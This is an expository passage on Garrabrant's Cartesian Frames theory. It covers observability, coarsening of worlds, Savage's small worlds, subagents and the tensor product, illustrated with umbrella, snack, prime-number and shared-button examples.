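An agent may neither control nor observe a property. In Shah's climate example, the atmosphere "chooses" between a row with the worlds Hot and Neutral and a row with the worlds Neutral and Cool. It can ensure that the world is Hot or Neutral by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent Hot by not trapping it, but it controls nothing. It also observes only the trivial properties. Each column must lie entirely inside or entirely outside an observable set. One column contains Hot and Neutral, and the other contains Neutral and Cool. Since the columns share Neutral, an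 observable set contains either all three worlds or none.

### One option or one environment

An agent whose only option is a observes everything, because every conditional policy has the form "if S, do a; otherwise, do a", which amounts to doing a. Garrabrant illustrates this with a powerless bystander whose frame has a single row and a column for each of the four umbrella worlds. All sixteen subsets of W are observable for the bystander, and none is controllable.

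If we swap the rows and columns of this frame, we get an agent that decides about both the umbrella and the weather and faces only one environment option. This agent can pick any world, so it controls all fourteen subsets of W other than W and the empty set. It observes only W and the empty set, because its single column contains all four worlds. In general, an agent that faces a single environment option observes a property only if the property holds in every world of its matrix or in none.

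Observability concerns what an agent can condition its choices on, not whether it can find something out, for instance by turning on the Weather Channel. This is Garrabrant's answer to readers he expects to object that the all-powerful agent should also be all-knowing and the bystander blind. The bystander satisfies the condition vacuously. The all-powerful agent fails it because it could always use its power to falsify the property it was supposed to respond to.

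An agent can lose observables when it gains options. If a person's only option is to carry the umbrella, her matrix has the single row u, and she observes every subset of W. If we also let her leave the umbrella at home, we get the frame without a window, in which she observes only the trivial sets. If we then add the rows u↔r and u↔s, she can observe rain. Adding rows never removes ensurable or controllable sets, however. Deleting columns preserves everything the agent could ensure, control or observe.

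The number of observable sets is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent knows. If a stone is modelled as an agent with one option, every set is observable for it. Observability is informative about an agent only when the agent's choices make a difference in the worlds concerned.

### Sets of worlds in place of sensors and motors

An agent that can ensure a property can also ensure everything that follows from it, and an agent that can observe some properties can also observe every logical combination of them. Garrabrant does not distinguish an agent's immediate motor output from its later effects, or its immediate sensory data from what the agent can infer from them, although models of agents usually do.

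This deals with his complaint about the speaker's output. In a frame, "her mouth moves in this way" and "she utters these words" are two sets of worlds. If she can ensure both, we don't have to choose one of them as the motor variable. We also don't have to choose a sensor variable for what she perceives.

Decision theory has a similar idea. *Cartesian Frames* cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". If we identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, Jeffrey's acts are the ensurable sets.

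Sets of worlds also belong to no particular agent, so one agent can observe what another controls. Take the dual of the umbrella frame, in which the weather occupies the agent's position, and add two rows, "rain if and only if she has the umbrella" and "rain if and only if she has none":

| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| **r** | ur | nr |
| **s** | us | ns |
| **r↔u** | ur | ns |
| **r↔n** | us | nr |

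The weather in this frame observes {ur, us}, the property that the person has an umbrella. If we swap the rows and columns so that the person is the agent again, she controls the same property. A more realistic example is a conversation between two people, where one person controls what is said and the other can respond to it.

Because this approach is so general, a frame may not show how an agent observes something. The person at the window and a person who hears rain on the roof have the same matrix, unless the worlds in W include the difference. A modeller who wants to study a particular sensor has to include the sensor's state in the worlds.

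### Splitting the agent in two

Across the posts, Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observability. One of them extends the test for conditional policies from a single set of worlds to a variable with any finite number of values. Let V be a finite partition of W. An instruction is a function f from V to A, which assigns one of the agent's options to each part of V. The agent observes V if, for every instruction f, it has an option a that follows f. This means that for every e, if the world a·e lies in the part P, then a·e = f(P)·e.

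The person at the window has 4 × 4 = 16 possible instructions for the rain partition. One is "if it rains, do n; if the sun shines, do u↔r". In the sun, u↔r means leaving the umbrella at home, so this instruction gives the same outcomes as n. Each of the sixteen instructions gives the same outcomes as one of her four rows, so she observes the rain partition. An agent observes a partition in this sense exactly when each of its parts is an observable set.

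A definition in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* looks very different at first. According to it, an agent can observe S if we can split the agent into two, one of which makes the choices when S is true and the other when S is false. To put the two back together, Garrabrant uses an operation called the product. Let C₀ = (A, E, ·) and C₁ = (B, F, ⋆) be two frames over W. Their product, C₀ & C₁, has these components:

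- the agent's options are all pairs (a, b), with a from A and b from B
- the environment's options are all the elements of E together with all the elements of F, treated as distinct
- the pair (a, b) leads to a·e when the environment chooses e from E, and to b⋆f when it chooses f from F

In a product C₀ & C₁ of two frames, the agent has to prepare a choice for each frame, and the environment decides which one it faces. S is observable if C is biextensionally equivalent to such a product in which C₀ contains only worlds inside S and C₁ only worlds outside S.

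We can find the two frames by assumption. For the person at the window, assume first that it rains, which deletes column s. Rows u and u↔r are now duplicates, and so are n and u↔s, which leaves a frame with two options and the worlds ur and nr. If we assume instead that the sun shines, we get a frame with two options and the worlds us and ns. Their product is:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **(u, u)** | ur | us |
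| **(n, n)** | nr | ns |
| **(u, n)** | ur | ns |
| **(n, u)** | nr | us |

This is the original frame with new names, so the person at the window is equivalent to a pair of agents, one promised rain and the other promised sun.

The same procedure shows why the other agents cannot observe rain. If we split the frame of the person without a window, we get the same two smaller frames. Their product again has four rows, but her original frame has only two, so they are not equivalent. In the pessimist's frame, column p contains one world with rain and one with sun, so we delete it whichever weather we assume, and the product cannot restore it. An agent therefore fails to observe a property either because it lacks some conditional policy or because its own choice affects the property.

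The two definitions agree because the pair (a, b) in the product has the same effect as the policy "if S, do a; otherwise, do b" in the original frame. If S is observable under the original definition, every pair corresponds to an option the agent already has. Conversely, a product contains every pair, so its agent has an option for every policy that depends on S.

Garrabrant also uses the split to prove again that nothing is both controllable and observable. Suppose S is observable and the agent can ensure it. Then some pair (a, b) leads to worlds in S in every column of the product, including the columns from C₁. But C₁ contains only worlds outside S, so it has no columns. If the agent can also prevent S, then by the same reasoning C₀ has no columns either, so the original environment must have been empty.

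### An all-or-nothing test

Shah calls observability a very black-or-white criterion, because an agent that lacks a single conditional policy on a property does not observe it at all. The umbrella example shows how severe this is. Suppose the person at the window has every option except u↔s, the perverse policy of carrying an umbrella only in the sun:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
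| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns |

She can look outside and take her umbrella exactly when she needs it. But the policy "if it rains, do n; otherwise, do u" now has no row, so rain is not observable. She also loses control over whether her umbrella matches the weather, because she can no longer guarantee a mismatch. Her controllable and observable sets are the same as those of the person without a window. Only their ensurable sets differ, because she can guarantee a match and the other person cannot.

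One can reply that she does have the perverse option but never wants to use it. A frame represents what an agent could do, whatever its preferences, so the modeller should then include its row. This is a good answer when the missing policy is only unattractive, but it doesn't help when the agent lacks the policy or when its information is imperfect, as information from any real sensor is.

Suppose it can also drizzle, and that drizzle sometimes looks like rain through the window and sometimes like sun. The worlds ud and nd record drizzle with and without an umbrella, but not how the sky looked:

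| | r | s | drizzle that looks like rain | drizzle that looks like sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | ur | us | ud | ud |
| **never carry** | nr | ns | nd | nd |
| **carry if it looks like rain** | ur | ns | ud | nd |
| **carry if it looks like sun** | nr | us | nd | ud |

She observes neither rain nor sun, even though she never confuses the two. To observe rain she would need, among other things, a way to carry the umbrella in rain and leave it at home in all drizzle, but she can't tell some drizzle from rain.

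Garrabrant mentions a weaker notion than observability in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. An agent can distinguish two non-overlapping sets of worlds S and T if, for any options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that copies a₀ in the worlds in S, a₁ in the worlds in T, and either a₀ or a₁ in each remaining world. The person in the drizzle example can distinguish rain from sun in this sense. Observability is the special case in which T contains every world outside S. Garrabrant says he may want the more general notion at some point, but he builds his theory on observability.

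In a later comment he suggests another way to weaken the test, which is to first move any influence the agent has over S into the environment, and then ask whether what remains of the agent can observe S. He thinks this might fit philosophical intuition better.

He also suggests an approach to approximate observation that starts from another of the eight definitions. We again split the agent into one part for S and one for its complement, but the parts work as a team and neither is guaranteed anything about which worlds will occur. Instead, as Shah explains, each part has no power in the worlds that belong to the other. The part responsible for rain still makes a choice when the sun shines, but that choice has no effect.

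Garrabrant prefers this definition, although it is more complicated, because he thinks it handles approximate cases better, such as a part of the agent that has only a very small effect in the worlds where it doesn't make its observation. In the drizzle example, the part that acts when the sky looks like rain has no effect in the sun and some effect in drizzle. If drizzle is rare, we might say that this part nearly observes rain. But a frame contains no probabilities, so the modeller would have to add how often it drizzles to give "nearly" a definite meaning.

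## What changes when the worlds are described more coarsely

Suppose we only care whether the person gets wet. We can then replace the four worlds with two, wet and dry: nr becomes wet, and ur, us and ns become dry. If we make this replacement in every cell of her frame in the room without a window, we get:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | dry | dry |
| **n** | wet | dry |

Garrabrant defines the general operation in his fifth post, *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020). Let W be a set of refined worlds, V a set of coarse worlds, and p a function from W to V. From a frame (A, E, ·) over W we get a frame (A, E, ⋆) over V by setting

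a⋆e = p(a·e)

The rows and columns stay the same, and only the entries change. p can be any function, but Garrabrant calls V a coarse version of W only if every coarse world comes from at least one refined world. Each coarse world then stands for a group of refined ones, so V amounts to a partition of W. Any variable is therefore also a coarse description, with the variable's values as its worlds.

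The earlier step from a frame to a game in normal form also replaced worlds with coarser ones. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats a pair of payoffs as a coarse world, made up of all the worlds in which the agent and the environment receive those payoffs.

### Fruit and chocolate

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* works through an example in which the coarse worlds are levels of enjoyment. Someone ends up with an apple (a), an orange (o) or chocolate (c). She enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, so p(a) = p(o) = 2 and p(c) = 3. She can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment determines what is available:

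| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | o | a | c | c |
| **don't ask** | o | a | o | a |

This frame has no duplicate rows or columns. Now we replace each snack with her enjoyment of it:

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
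| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two columns without chocolate are now duplicates, and so are the two columns with it. If we keep one of each, four columns collapse to two:

| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The only fact about the environment that still matters is whether there is any chocolate. A person who is only ever offered apples, with or without chocolate, has a different refined frame but the same coarse one. Coarsening can thus make inequivalent frames equivalent, but it never does the reverse, because duplicate rows or columns remain duplicates when we replace their entries.

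A morphism (g, h) also remains a morphism after the replacement, because if a·h(f) and g(a)⋆f are the same refined world, p sends them to the same coarse world. An agent that was at least as strong as another in this sense therefore remains so.

### Control stays the same, but observability can grow

To compare what an agent can do at the two levels, we need a property that both descriptions can express. Such a property corresponds to a set T of coarse worlds and the set S of all refined worlds that p sends into T. For "she stays dry", T = {dry} and S = {ur, us, ns}. The coarse description can't express "she has an umbrella", because the coarse world dry includes refined worlds with an umbrella and one without.

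A row lies entirely inside S exactly when the corresponding coarse row lies entirely inside T. The agent can therefore ensure S in the refined frame if and only if it can ensure T in the coarse one, and the same holds for preventing and controlling. In both umbrella frames, the person can take the umbrella to ensure that she stays dry, but she cannot ensure that she gets wet.

If the agent can observe S in the refined frame, it can observe T in the coarse frame, but the converse may not hold. Observing S means having an option for every policy of the form "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁". In each column, such an option leads to the same refined world as whichever of a₀ and a₁ the policy calls for, so it also leads to the same coarse world. The converse can fail because different refined worlds can correspond to the same coarse world, so an option that doesn't copy a₀ in the refined frame may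 copy it in the coarse frame.

Sometimes an agent can observe more under a coarser description only because that description leaves out what the agent decides. The person without a window cannot observe rain. Suppose we use worlds that record the weather but leave out the umbrella, which is the only thing she could decide. Both of her rows become "rain, sun", so she has in effect one option, and an agent with one option observes everything. She therefore counts as observing rain, though she knows no more about the weather than before.

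Coarsening is also limited in what it can make observable. An agent cannot observe a property if some column contains both worlds with the property and worlds without it. Coarsening leaves that column mixed, as long as the coarse description can still express the property. It can make up for a missing conditional policy, but it can't remove the agent's influence over the property. In the pessimist's frame, where the weather may depend on whether she takes the umbrella, no coarse description that records rain makes rain observable.

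### The prime-number example

Garrabrant's own example of a gain is more interesting because the agent still has real choices afterwards. An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The environment has two options, a prime number or a non-prime one. The AI has six strategies. It can compute the answer and then answer correctly or incorrectly, which makes it hot either way. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cold. Or it can waste energy and then say "prime" or "not prime", which also makes it hot.

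Each world records whether the number was prime, whether the answer was right, and whether the AI is hot:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | prime, right, hot | not prime, right, hot |
| **compute, answer wrongly** | prime, wrong, hot | not prime, wrong, hot |
| **say "prime" without thinking** | prime, right, cold | not prime, wrong, cold |
| **say "not prime" without thinking** | prime, wrong, cold | not prime, right, cold |
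| **waste energy, say "prime"** | prime, right, hot | not prime, wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | prime, wrong, hot | not prime, right, hot |

To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need, among others, an option for this policy: "if it is prime, say 'prime' without thinking; otherwise, say 'not prime' without thinking". The row for this policy would have to be:

| | prime | not prime |
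|---|---|---|
| **missing row** | prime, right, cold | not prime, right, cold |

No strategy has this row, because the AI can be right about every number only by computing, and computing makes it hot. Each column contains four different worlds, so an AI that observed primality would need all 4 × 4 = 16 combinations as rows. This one has six, so ten are missing, and one missing row is enough to make primality unobservable.

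Now let p delete the information about heat. The two wasteful strategies become duplicates of the two unthinking ones, which leaves four rows:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **answer correctly** | prime, right | not prime, right |
| **answer wrongly** | prime, wrong | not prime, wrong |
| **say "prime"** | prime, right | not prime, wrong |
| **say "not prime"** | prime, wrong | not prime, right |

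Each column contains two worlds, and there is a row for each of the four combinations. The AI can therefore observe whether the number is prime. In particular, "if it is prime, say 'prime'; otherwise, say 'not prime'" is now the same as answering correctly. This frame is the same as the frame of the person at the window, apart from the names.

In both frames, the AI controls whether its answer is right, because it can compute and then answer correctly or incorrectly. But whether it can observe primality depends on which detail we drop. If the worlds recorded heat but not whether the answer was right, the AI still could not observe primality, since it has no strategy that makes it hot for prime numbers and cold for the others.

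In the refined frame, the two unthinking strategies prevent the AI from observing primality. If we delete their rows, the four remaining strategies all make the AI hot and include every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI could observe primality even in the refined description. Adding the option of answering without effort removes this ability, because a conditional policy would have to reproduce the effortless result exactly.

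### Why observation is relative to a description

Garrabrant concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the property. An option that carries out a conditional policy must lead to the same worlds as the options it copies, and whether two results count as the same depends on which details the worlds include. The AI's internal state differs depending on whether it computes its answer or gives the same answer without thinking, but the coarse worlds don't include that difference.

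The same is true of the person at the window. Suppose the worlds record whether she looked outside, and that without looking she can either always carry the umbrella or always leave it. To observe rain, she would now need to be able to carry it in the rain and leave it in the sun without looking in either case, which she can't do. Rain was observable in the earlier frame partly because its worlds left out how she learned about the weather.

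This goes against the ordinary meaning of "observe". We would say that the AI finds out whether the number is prime whenever it computes the answer, with or without a thermometer on its casing. Garrabrant's definition is stricter, since it requires the response to leave no trace other than itself. In a full physical description, almost any real sensing or computing would leave some other trace, so real agents would probably observe very little. I think the refined frame is still useful because it shows that the AI cannot be reliably right without using energy. A modeller who cares about energy should include the heat, and one who cares only about answers can leave it out, but the theory gives no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

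In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant compares this gain in observability with the gain an agent makes when it learns something at a particular time, and he suggests that one definition might cover both. A reader replied with an argument that the two gains differ. The gain that comes with time involves moving part of the agent's choice into the environment, which never changes the set of worlds that appear in the matrix. We can represent the loss of information about heat by replacing every cold world with the corresponding hot one, which removes the cold worlds from the set. The reader called the argument only suggestive, and it does not rule out a definition that covers both gains in some other way.

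### From coarse worlds back to refined ones

Each refined world belongs to exactly one coarse world, so there is only one way to coarsen a frame once V is fixed. Going back is harder because several refined worlds can belong to the same coarse world. If all we know is that the person is dry, the refined world could be ur, us or ns.

We could choose one refined world for each coarse world, which gives a function q from V to W with p(q(v)) = v for every v. But there may be many such functions, and picking one would be arbitrary. Garrabrant instead lets the environment choose. If Q is the set of all these functions and (B, F, ⋆) is the coarse frame, the refined frame has the same agent options B, the environment options F × Q, and the outcome

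b⋄(f, q) = q(b⋆f)

In words, the agent and the environment first determine a coarse world, and the environment's function q then fills in the details.

For the snacks, level 3 can only mean chocolate, but level 2 can mean an apple or an orange. Q therefore has two functions, and the two-column frame becomes:

| | fruit only, apple | fruit only, orange | fruit and chocolate, apple | fruit and chocolate, orange |
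|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | a | o | c | c |
| **don't ask** | a | o | a | o |

This is the frame we started from, with its columns in a different order. We recover it because the person never had any control over which fruit was available.

The person with the umbrella is less fortunate. Wet can only mean nr, but dry can mean ur, us or ns, so Q has three functions. Her coarse frame has two columns, and the refined one has six:

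| | r, dry = ur | r, dry = us | r, dry = ns | s, dry = ur | s, dry = us | s, dry = ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | ns | ur | us | ns |
| **n** | nr | nr | nr | ur | us | ns |

The labels r, s, u and n no longer mean what they did. In the third column, for example, she picks row u and ends up without an umbrella on a sunny day. The environment now chooses every detail that the coarse worlds left out, including whether she carries an umbrella when she is dry. The original column for sun, with us above ns, is missing because both of these worlds are dry, and a function q must send dry to the same refined world in both rows.

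This way of adding detail assumes that the agent affects the details only through the coarse world. That was true of the fruit, but not of the umbrella or the AI's heat. If we coarsen and then refine the AI's frame, the AI loses control over whether it gets hot but keeps the ability to observe primality that it gained from coarsening.

If we refine the coarse frame in this way and then coarsen the result, we get several copies of each original column, so the final frame is equivalent to the one we started with.

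### Savage's small worlds

Savage's small worlds, which are limited descriptions of a decision, raise a related problem. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts two proverbs he used to explain the limits of his theory. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives tin can design as an example of a small world, where a manufacturer can safely claim that no other design uses less tin. An aircraft maker designing a flight control system faces a large world because operating conditions are complex and uncertain.

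Savage's problem, as stated in the 2021 paper on frames, is the question of what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best in a larger one.

Describing the worlds more coarsely can change which option is best. Suppose the chance of rain is one in ten, whether or not a person takes an umbrella. Getting wet is worth 0 to her, being dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 8, and being dry without one is worth 10. If the description distinguishes these three outcomes, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, so she should leave it. Now suppose a coarser description records only whether she is wet or dry. She is certain to be dry if she takes the umbrella and has a nine in ten chance of being dry if she leaves it, so taking it comes out better for any single value of "dry" that is higher than the value of "wet".

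The best act stays the same if all the refined worlds within each coarse world have the same value for the agent. Each row then has the same expected value in both descriptions, as long as we add the probabilities of columns when we merge them. The snack example meets this condition because the coarse worlds are the person's levels of enjoyment. But someone can check the condition only if she can already compare the refined worlds, and she may be using a small world because she lacks the concepts for a larger one.

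Automatically refining the coarse frame does not reveal the error either. In the first three columns of the six-column table, she stays dry in row u and gets wet in row n. The two rows agree in the other three columns, so taking the umbrella looks at least as good in every column. The advantage of leaving it came from the original column for sun, which the refinement did not recover.

If an act ensures a property in the small world, it also ensures the corresponding property in the larger one, provided that the small frame is a coarsening of the larger frame. The framework does not determine which act is best, because frames have no probabilities. The paper leaves adding probabilities over environments to future work, and cites the philosopher James Joyce, who in 1999 approached Savage's problem by studying how to refine a decision problem.

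*Rationality, decisions and large worlds* distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's small worlds. Under ambiguity, a person cannot settle on a single probability for each state, and a frame without probabilities does not help. Under option uncertainty, she cannot assign a unique consequence to her act in every state. A modeller can represent this in a frame by adding environment options that determine the consequence, much as the environment determined which fruit the person received. Under state space uncertainty, her list of states is incomplete, so something unforeseen can happen. Maps between descriptions do not help here, because someone must already have listed the worlds in both W and V before p can connect them.

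## Moving the line between agent and environment, and deriving time

We can also change which choices belong to the agent while leaving the worlds as they are, rather than making them coarser. The four umbrella worlds have already appeared in several frames, including one with the weather in the agent's position. In Shah's example of a sports match, if the agent is a whole team, its environment is the field and the opposing team. The environment also includes a player's teammates if the agent is that one player. Both frames describe the same set of possible matches.

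Garrabrant relates such frames through four operations, each of which turns one frame into another over the same worlds. Committing and assuming delete options, while externalising and internalising move part of a choice across the line between agent and environment.

### Committing and assuming

Shah illustrates the operations with Alice, who is deciding whether to cook or eat out. If she cooks, she also has to choose a recipe, and if she eats out, she has to choose a restaurant. Let the recipes be curry and soup, let the restaurants be a Thai place and a pizzeria, and let the environment determine whether a friend joins her:

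| | alone | friend joins |
|---|---|---|
| **curry** | curry, alone | curry, friend |
| **soup** | soup, alone | soup, friend |
| **Thai** | Thai, alone | Thai, friend |
| **pizza** | pizza, alone | pizza, friend |

To commit the agent to a set of options, we delete the rows for all its other options. If Alice commits to eating out, only the Thai and pizza rows remain, so she still has to choose a restaurant. We can also define a commitment by a set of worlds S, keeping only the rows whose worlds are all in S. If S is the set of worlds in which Alice eats out, we keep the same two rows.

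Giving up the options that guarantee a property is weaker than committing to its opposite. If the person in the room without a window gives up the options that guarantee she stays dry, row n is left. But if she commits to getting wet, no row is left, because none of her options guarantees that she gets wet.

Assuming does the same to columns, as when we removed the meteor from the person's frame. If Alice assumes that her friend will join her, she keeps all four rows and loses the column "alone". Assuming is the dual of committing, since we get the same result if we swap the agent and environment, commit, and swap them back.

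### Externalising and internalising

Suppose we want to treat the decision between cooking and eating out as part of Alice's environment, perhaps because her housemate makes it. Alice still chooses the recipe or the restaurant. Externalising the decision produces the new frame in three steps.

First, we divide her options into a partition B. Here B has the parts home = {curry, soup} and out = {Thai, pizza}. Next, we form the set A/B of all functions q that pick one option from each part. These functions are the new agent's options, and there are 2 × 2 = 4 of them, such as "curry at home, Thai if out". Finally, we give the choice of a part to the environment, whose options are now pairs (b, e) of a part and an old environment option. The resulting world is

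q⋆(b, e) = q(b)·e

In words, the environment selects the part b, the function q says which option Alice takes in that part, and this option meets the old environment e as before:

| | home, alone | home, friend | out, alone | out, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **curry, Thai** | curry, alone | curry, friend | Thai, alone | Thai, friend |
| **curry, pizza** | curry, alone | curry, friend | pizza, alone | pizza, friend |
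| **soup, Thai** | soup, alone | soup, friend | Thai, alone | Thai, friend |
| **soup, pizza** | soup, alone | soup, friend | pizza, alone | pizza, friend |

Alice no longer controls whether she eats at home, since every row contains both worlds where she does and worlds where she doesn't. But she can now observe it, because for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first when she eats at home and the second when she doesn't.

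We could also externalise the other half of the decision. The agent's options are then the two parts, and the environment supplies the function q along with the old environment option, which makes eight columns. Shah compares the two halves to a high-level planner that sets a goal and a low-level policy that pursues it. The agent is the planner in this frame and the policy in the table above.

A modeller can also start from a variable V and derive the partition B of A from it. According to the glossary *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, two options belong to the same part of B if they lead to the same part of V in every column. For the variable "home or out", this rule gives the partition we used. For the variable "does the friend come?", all four options give the same answer in every column, so B has a single part and externalising changes nothing.

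Internalising moves a choice from the environment to the agent, and it is the dual of externalising. With F as a partition of the environment's options, the four operations are:

| Operation | Agent options | Environment options | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit** to a subset B of A | B | E | b·e |
| **Assume** a subset F of E | A | F | a·f |
| **Externalise** a partition B of A | A/B | B × E | q(b)·e |
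| **Internalise** a partition F of E | F × A | E/F | a·q(f) |

If we internalise "home or out" in the reduced frame, Alice gets that decision back. Her rows collapse to the original four, because a plan for eating out makes no difference once she has decided to cook. Without the friend, this would be the frame we started from. With the friend, each new environment option pairs one column for home with one for out, which gives four columns instead of two. The new ones are "the friend comes only if Alice cooks" and "the friend comes only if Alice eats out". They appear because assigning both decisions to the environment lost the information that the friend's decision was independent of "home or out".

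The mismatch between the two operations is even clearer in the umbrella frame. Externalising rain does nothing to the frame without a window, because the weather is already in the environment. Internalising rain gives the person control of the weather, so she can pick any of the four worlds and the frame has a single column. If we then externalise rain, we get the frame of the person at the window, where her options are the four functions that pick one world with rain and one with sun.

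Moving the weather to her side and back lets her respond to it, because externalising a variable always leaves the agent with every possible response to that variable. The person who already had a window gets back the frame she started with. Garrabrant turns this into another of his eight definitions of observability: an agent with at least one option observes a variable if internalising the variable and then externalising it gives back an equivalent frame.

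### Commitments and team members

Alice, once she has committed to eating out, is in some sense a part of Alice, and a footballer is a part of a team. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant calls both of these subagents but defines them differently. An agent that has made a commitment is an additive subagent of the agent it was before, with fewer options. A team member is a multiplicative subagent of the team, with less refined options, since each option settles only part of what the team does.

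In the footballer example, a function f(x, y, z) gives the world resulting from three choices: the player's choice x, the teammates' choice y, and the choice z of everyone and everything else. In the team's frame, the rows are the pairs (x, y) and the columns are the options z. In the player's frame, the rows are the options x and the columns are the pairs (y, z). Both frames use the same function and differ only in whether y belongs to the agent or the environment. A commitment instead removes the rows that the agent gave up and leaves the columns unchanged.

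The names come from how the options combine. If Alice can let either the part of her that picks between two recipes or the part that picks between two restaurants decide her evening, she has 2 + 2 options. If a coach directs two players who have two options each, the team has 2 × 2 options.

Both relationships are special cases of a more general one. To define it, we use a frame Z whose cells contain options of an agent D instead of worlds. A smaller agent picks a row of Z and something else picks a column. The cell where they meet contains the option D takes, and D's environment then determines the world. Any agent whose frame is equivalent to one built this way is a subagent of D. If Z has only one column, the smaller agent alone determines what D does, and it is an additive subagent. If every option of D appears somewhere in Z, it is a multiplicative subagent.

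In general Z can have several columns and still lack some of D's options. Suppose Alice refuses to cook soup and her housemate decides whether they eat at home. Z is then:

| | housemate: home | housemate: out |
|---|---|---|
| **Thai if out** | curry | Thai |
| **pizza if out** | curry | pizza |

This Alice is both a committed agent and a team member. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove in *Cartesian Frames* that every subagent relation combines the two. Committing the original agent to the options that appear in Z, here curry, Thai and pizza, gives an additive subagent. Every option that remains appears in Z, so the smaller agent is a multiplicative subagent of the committed one. In the example, Alice first gives up soup and then loses the decision about where to eat.

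### A team that shares one button

We can split a team into its members, so it would be useful to be able to reverse the process and compute the team's frame from theirs. Shah uses a game in which Alice and Bob each decide whether to press a button, and Garrabrant has a grimmer version in which the button destroys the Earth. The button goes off if at least one person presses it, and there are two worlds, on and off. Alice and Bob have the same frame:

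| | someone else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | on | on |
| **don't press** | on | off |

If Alice and Bob are the only people who can reach the button, their frame as a team has one row for each pair of choices and only one column:

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **both press** | on |
| **only Alice presses** | on |
| **only Bob presses** | on |
| **neither presses** | off |

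The team controls the button. Neither member does, because each can guarantee "on" but can't prevent it.

Garrabrant's operation for forming a team is the tensor product. Let Alice's frame be C = (A, E, ·) and Bob's D = (B, F, ⋆). The options of the team are all pairs (a, b). Its environment is harder to define, because Alice's environment includes Bob and Bob's includes Alice. As Garrabrant argues in *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, an environment for the team has to turn each choice by Bob into an environment for Alice, and each choice by Alice into an environment for Bob. It therefore consists of two functions, h from B to E and g from A to F, which must agree on the world for every a and b:

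a·h(b) = b⋆g(a)

The tensor product C ⊗ D has one environment option for each pair (g, h) that satisfies this condition. Such a pair is a morphism from C to the dual of D.

For the button there are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, which makes sixteen pairs. Suppose Alice presses. The left side is then "on" whatever Bob does, so the right side must also be "on" when Bob doesn't press. This forces g to send "press" to "someone else presses". By the same argument, h sends "press" to "someone else presses". What remains is the case in which neither of them presses. The left side depends on where h sends "don't press", and the right side on where g sends it, so both functions must send it to the same column. That leaves two pairs:

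| | nobody else presses | someone else always presses |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | on | on |
| **only Alice presses** | on | on |
| **only Bob presses** | on | on |
| **neither presses** | off | on |

The extra column belongs to a game with a third player, Charlie, who may also press the button. Alice's and Bob's frames do not rule him out. If Charlie exists, Alice's environment has four options, one for each combination of what Bob and Charlie do. In three of them Bob or Charlie presses, so those columns are duplicates and her frame collapses to the same 2×2 table as before. So we cannot recover the team's true frame from its members' frames. This matters because Alice and Bob can keep the button off if they are alone, but not if Charlie is there.

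Garrabrant allows for this by letting the modeller delete some columns of a tensor product, provided that splitting the resulting team again gives each member a frame equivalent to their original one. In the button game, the modeller can keep both columns or only the one in which nobody else presses. She cannot keep only the other column, because then the button would always be on and Alice's frame would be wrong. The two members' frames don't determine which of the two permitted teams is right.

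The ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed. When only Alice and Bob are playing, the possible worlds are "both", "Alice", "Bob" and "nobody". Every world in which Alice pressed differs from every world in which she didn't, so g has to send each of her choices to the column for the same choice. The same holds for h and Bob, which leaves a single pair and gives the true frame. If Charlie is also playing, Alice's frame contains worlds such as "Alice and Charlie", which distinguish it from her frame in the two-player game.

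Garrabrant makes the same point with a vote. Jack, Kate and Luke each vote on whether to have a party. If the worlds record all three votes, the tensor product of Jack's and Kate's frames has two environment options, one for each way Luke can vote. If they record only whether there is a party and the majority decides, the tensor product has six:

- there is never a party
- there is a party only if both Jack and Kate vote for it
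- Jack decides
- Kate decides
- one vote from Jack or Kate is enough
- there is always a party

Under majority rule, only two of these can occur. If Luke votes against the party, both Jack and Kate must vote for it, and if Luke votes for it, one of them is enough. But all six can occur if a coin flip determines whether the majority rules or one of the three becomes dictator. Jack's coarse frame is the same under both systems, and so is Kate's.

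A similar gap appears when we rebuild an agent from its commitments. Suppose Alice is in a prisoner's dilemma with Bob. Whether she commits to cooperating or to betraying him, her frame has one row and two columns, since Bob may cooperate or betray her. An agent that can choose between these two committed agents should be the original Alice. But Garrabrant's sum of the two frames has four columns, because each column specifies Bob's response to each commitment separately. In one of the two additional columns Bob copies Alice's move, and in the other he does the opposite. Bob could do neither without seeing her move first, so the modeller has to delete both columns, which again requires knowledge that the smaller frames do not contain.

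Two agents cannot form a team if they both control the same property. If Alice and Bob do, Alice has an option that guarantees the property and Bob has one that rules it out, but a team would be free to choose both at once. No world is compatible with that pair, so the tensor product has no columns. Garrabrant concludes that the operation makes sense only for agents that do not overlap, and in particular that an agent with any control cannot team up with itself.

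### Time as a sequence of partitions

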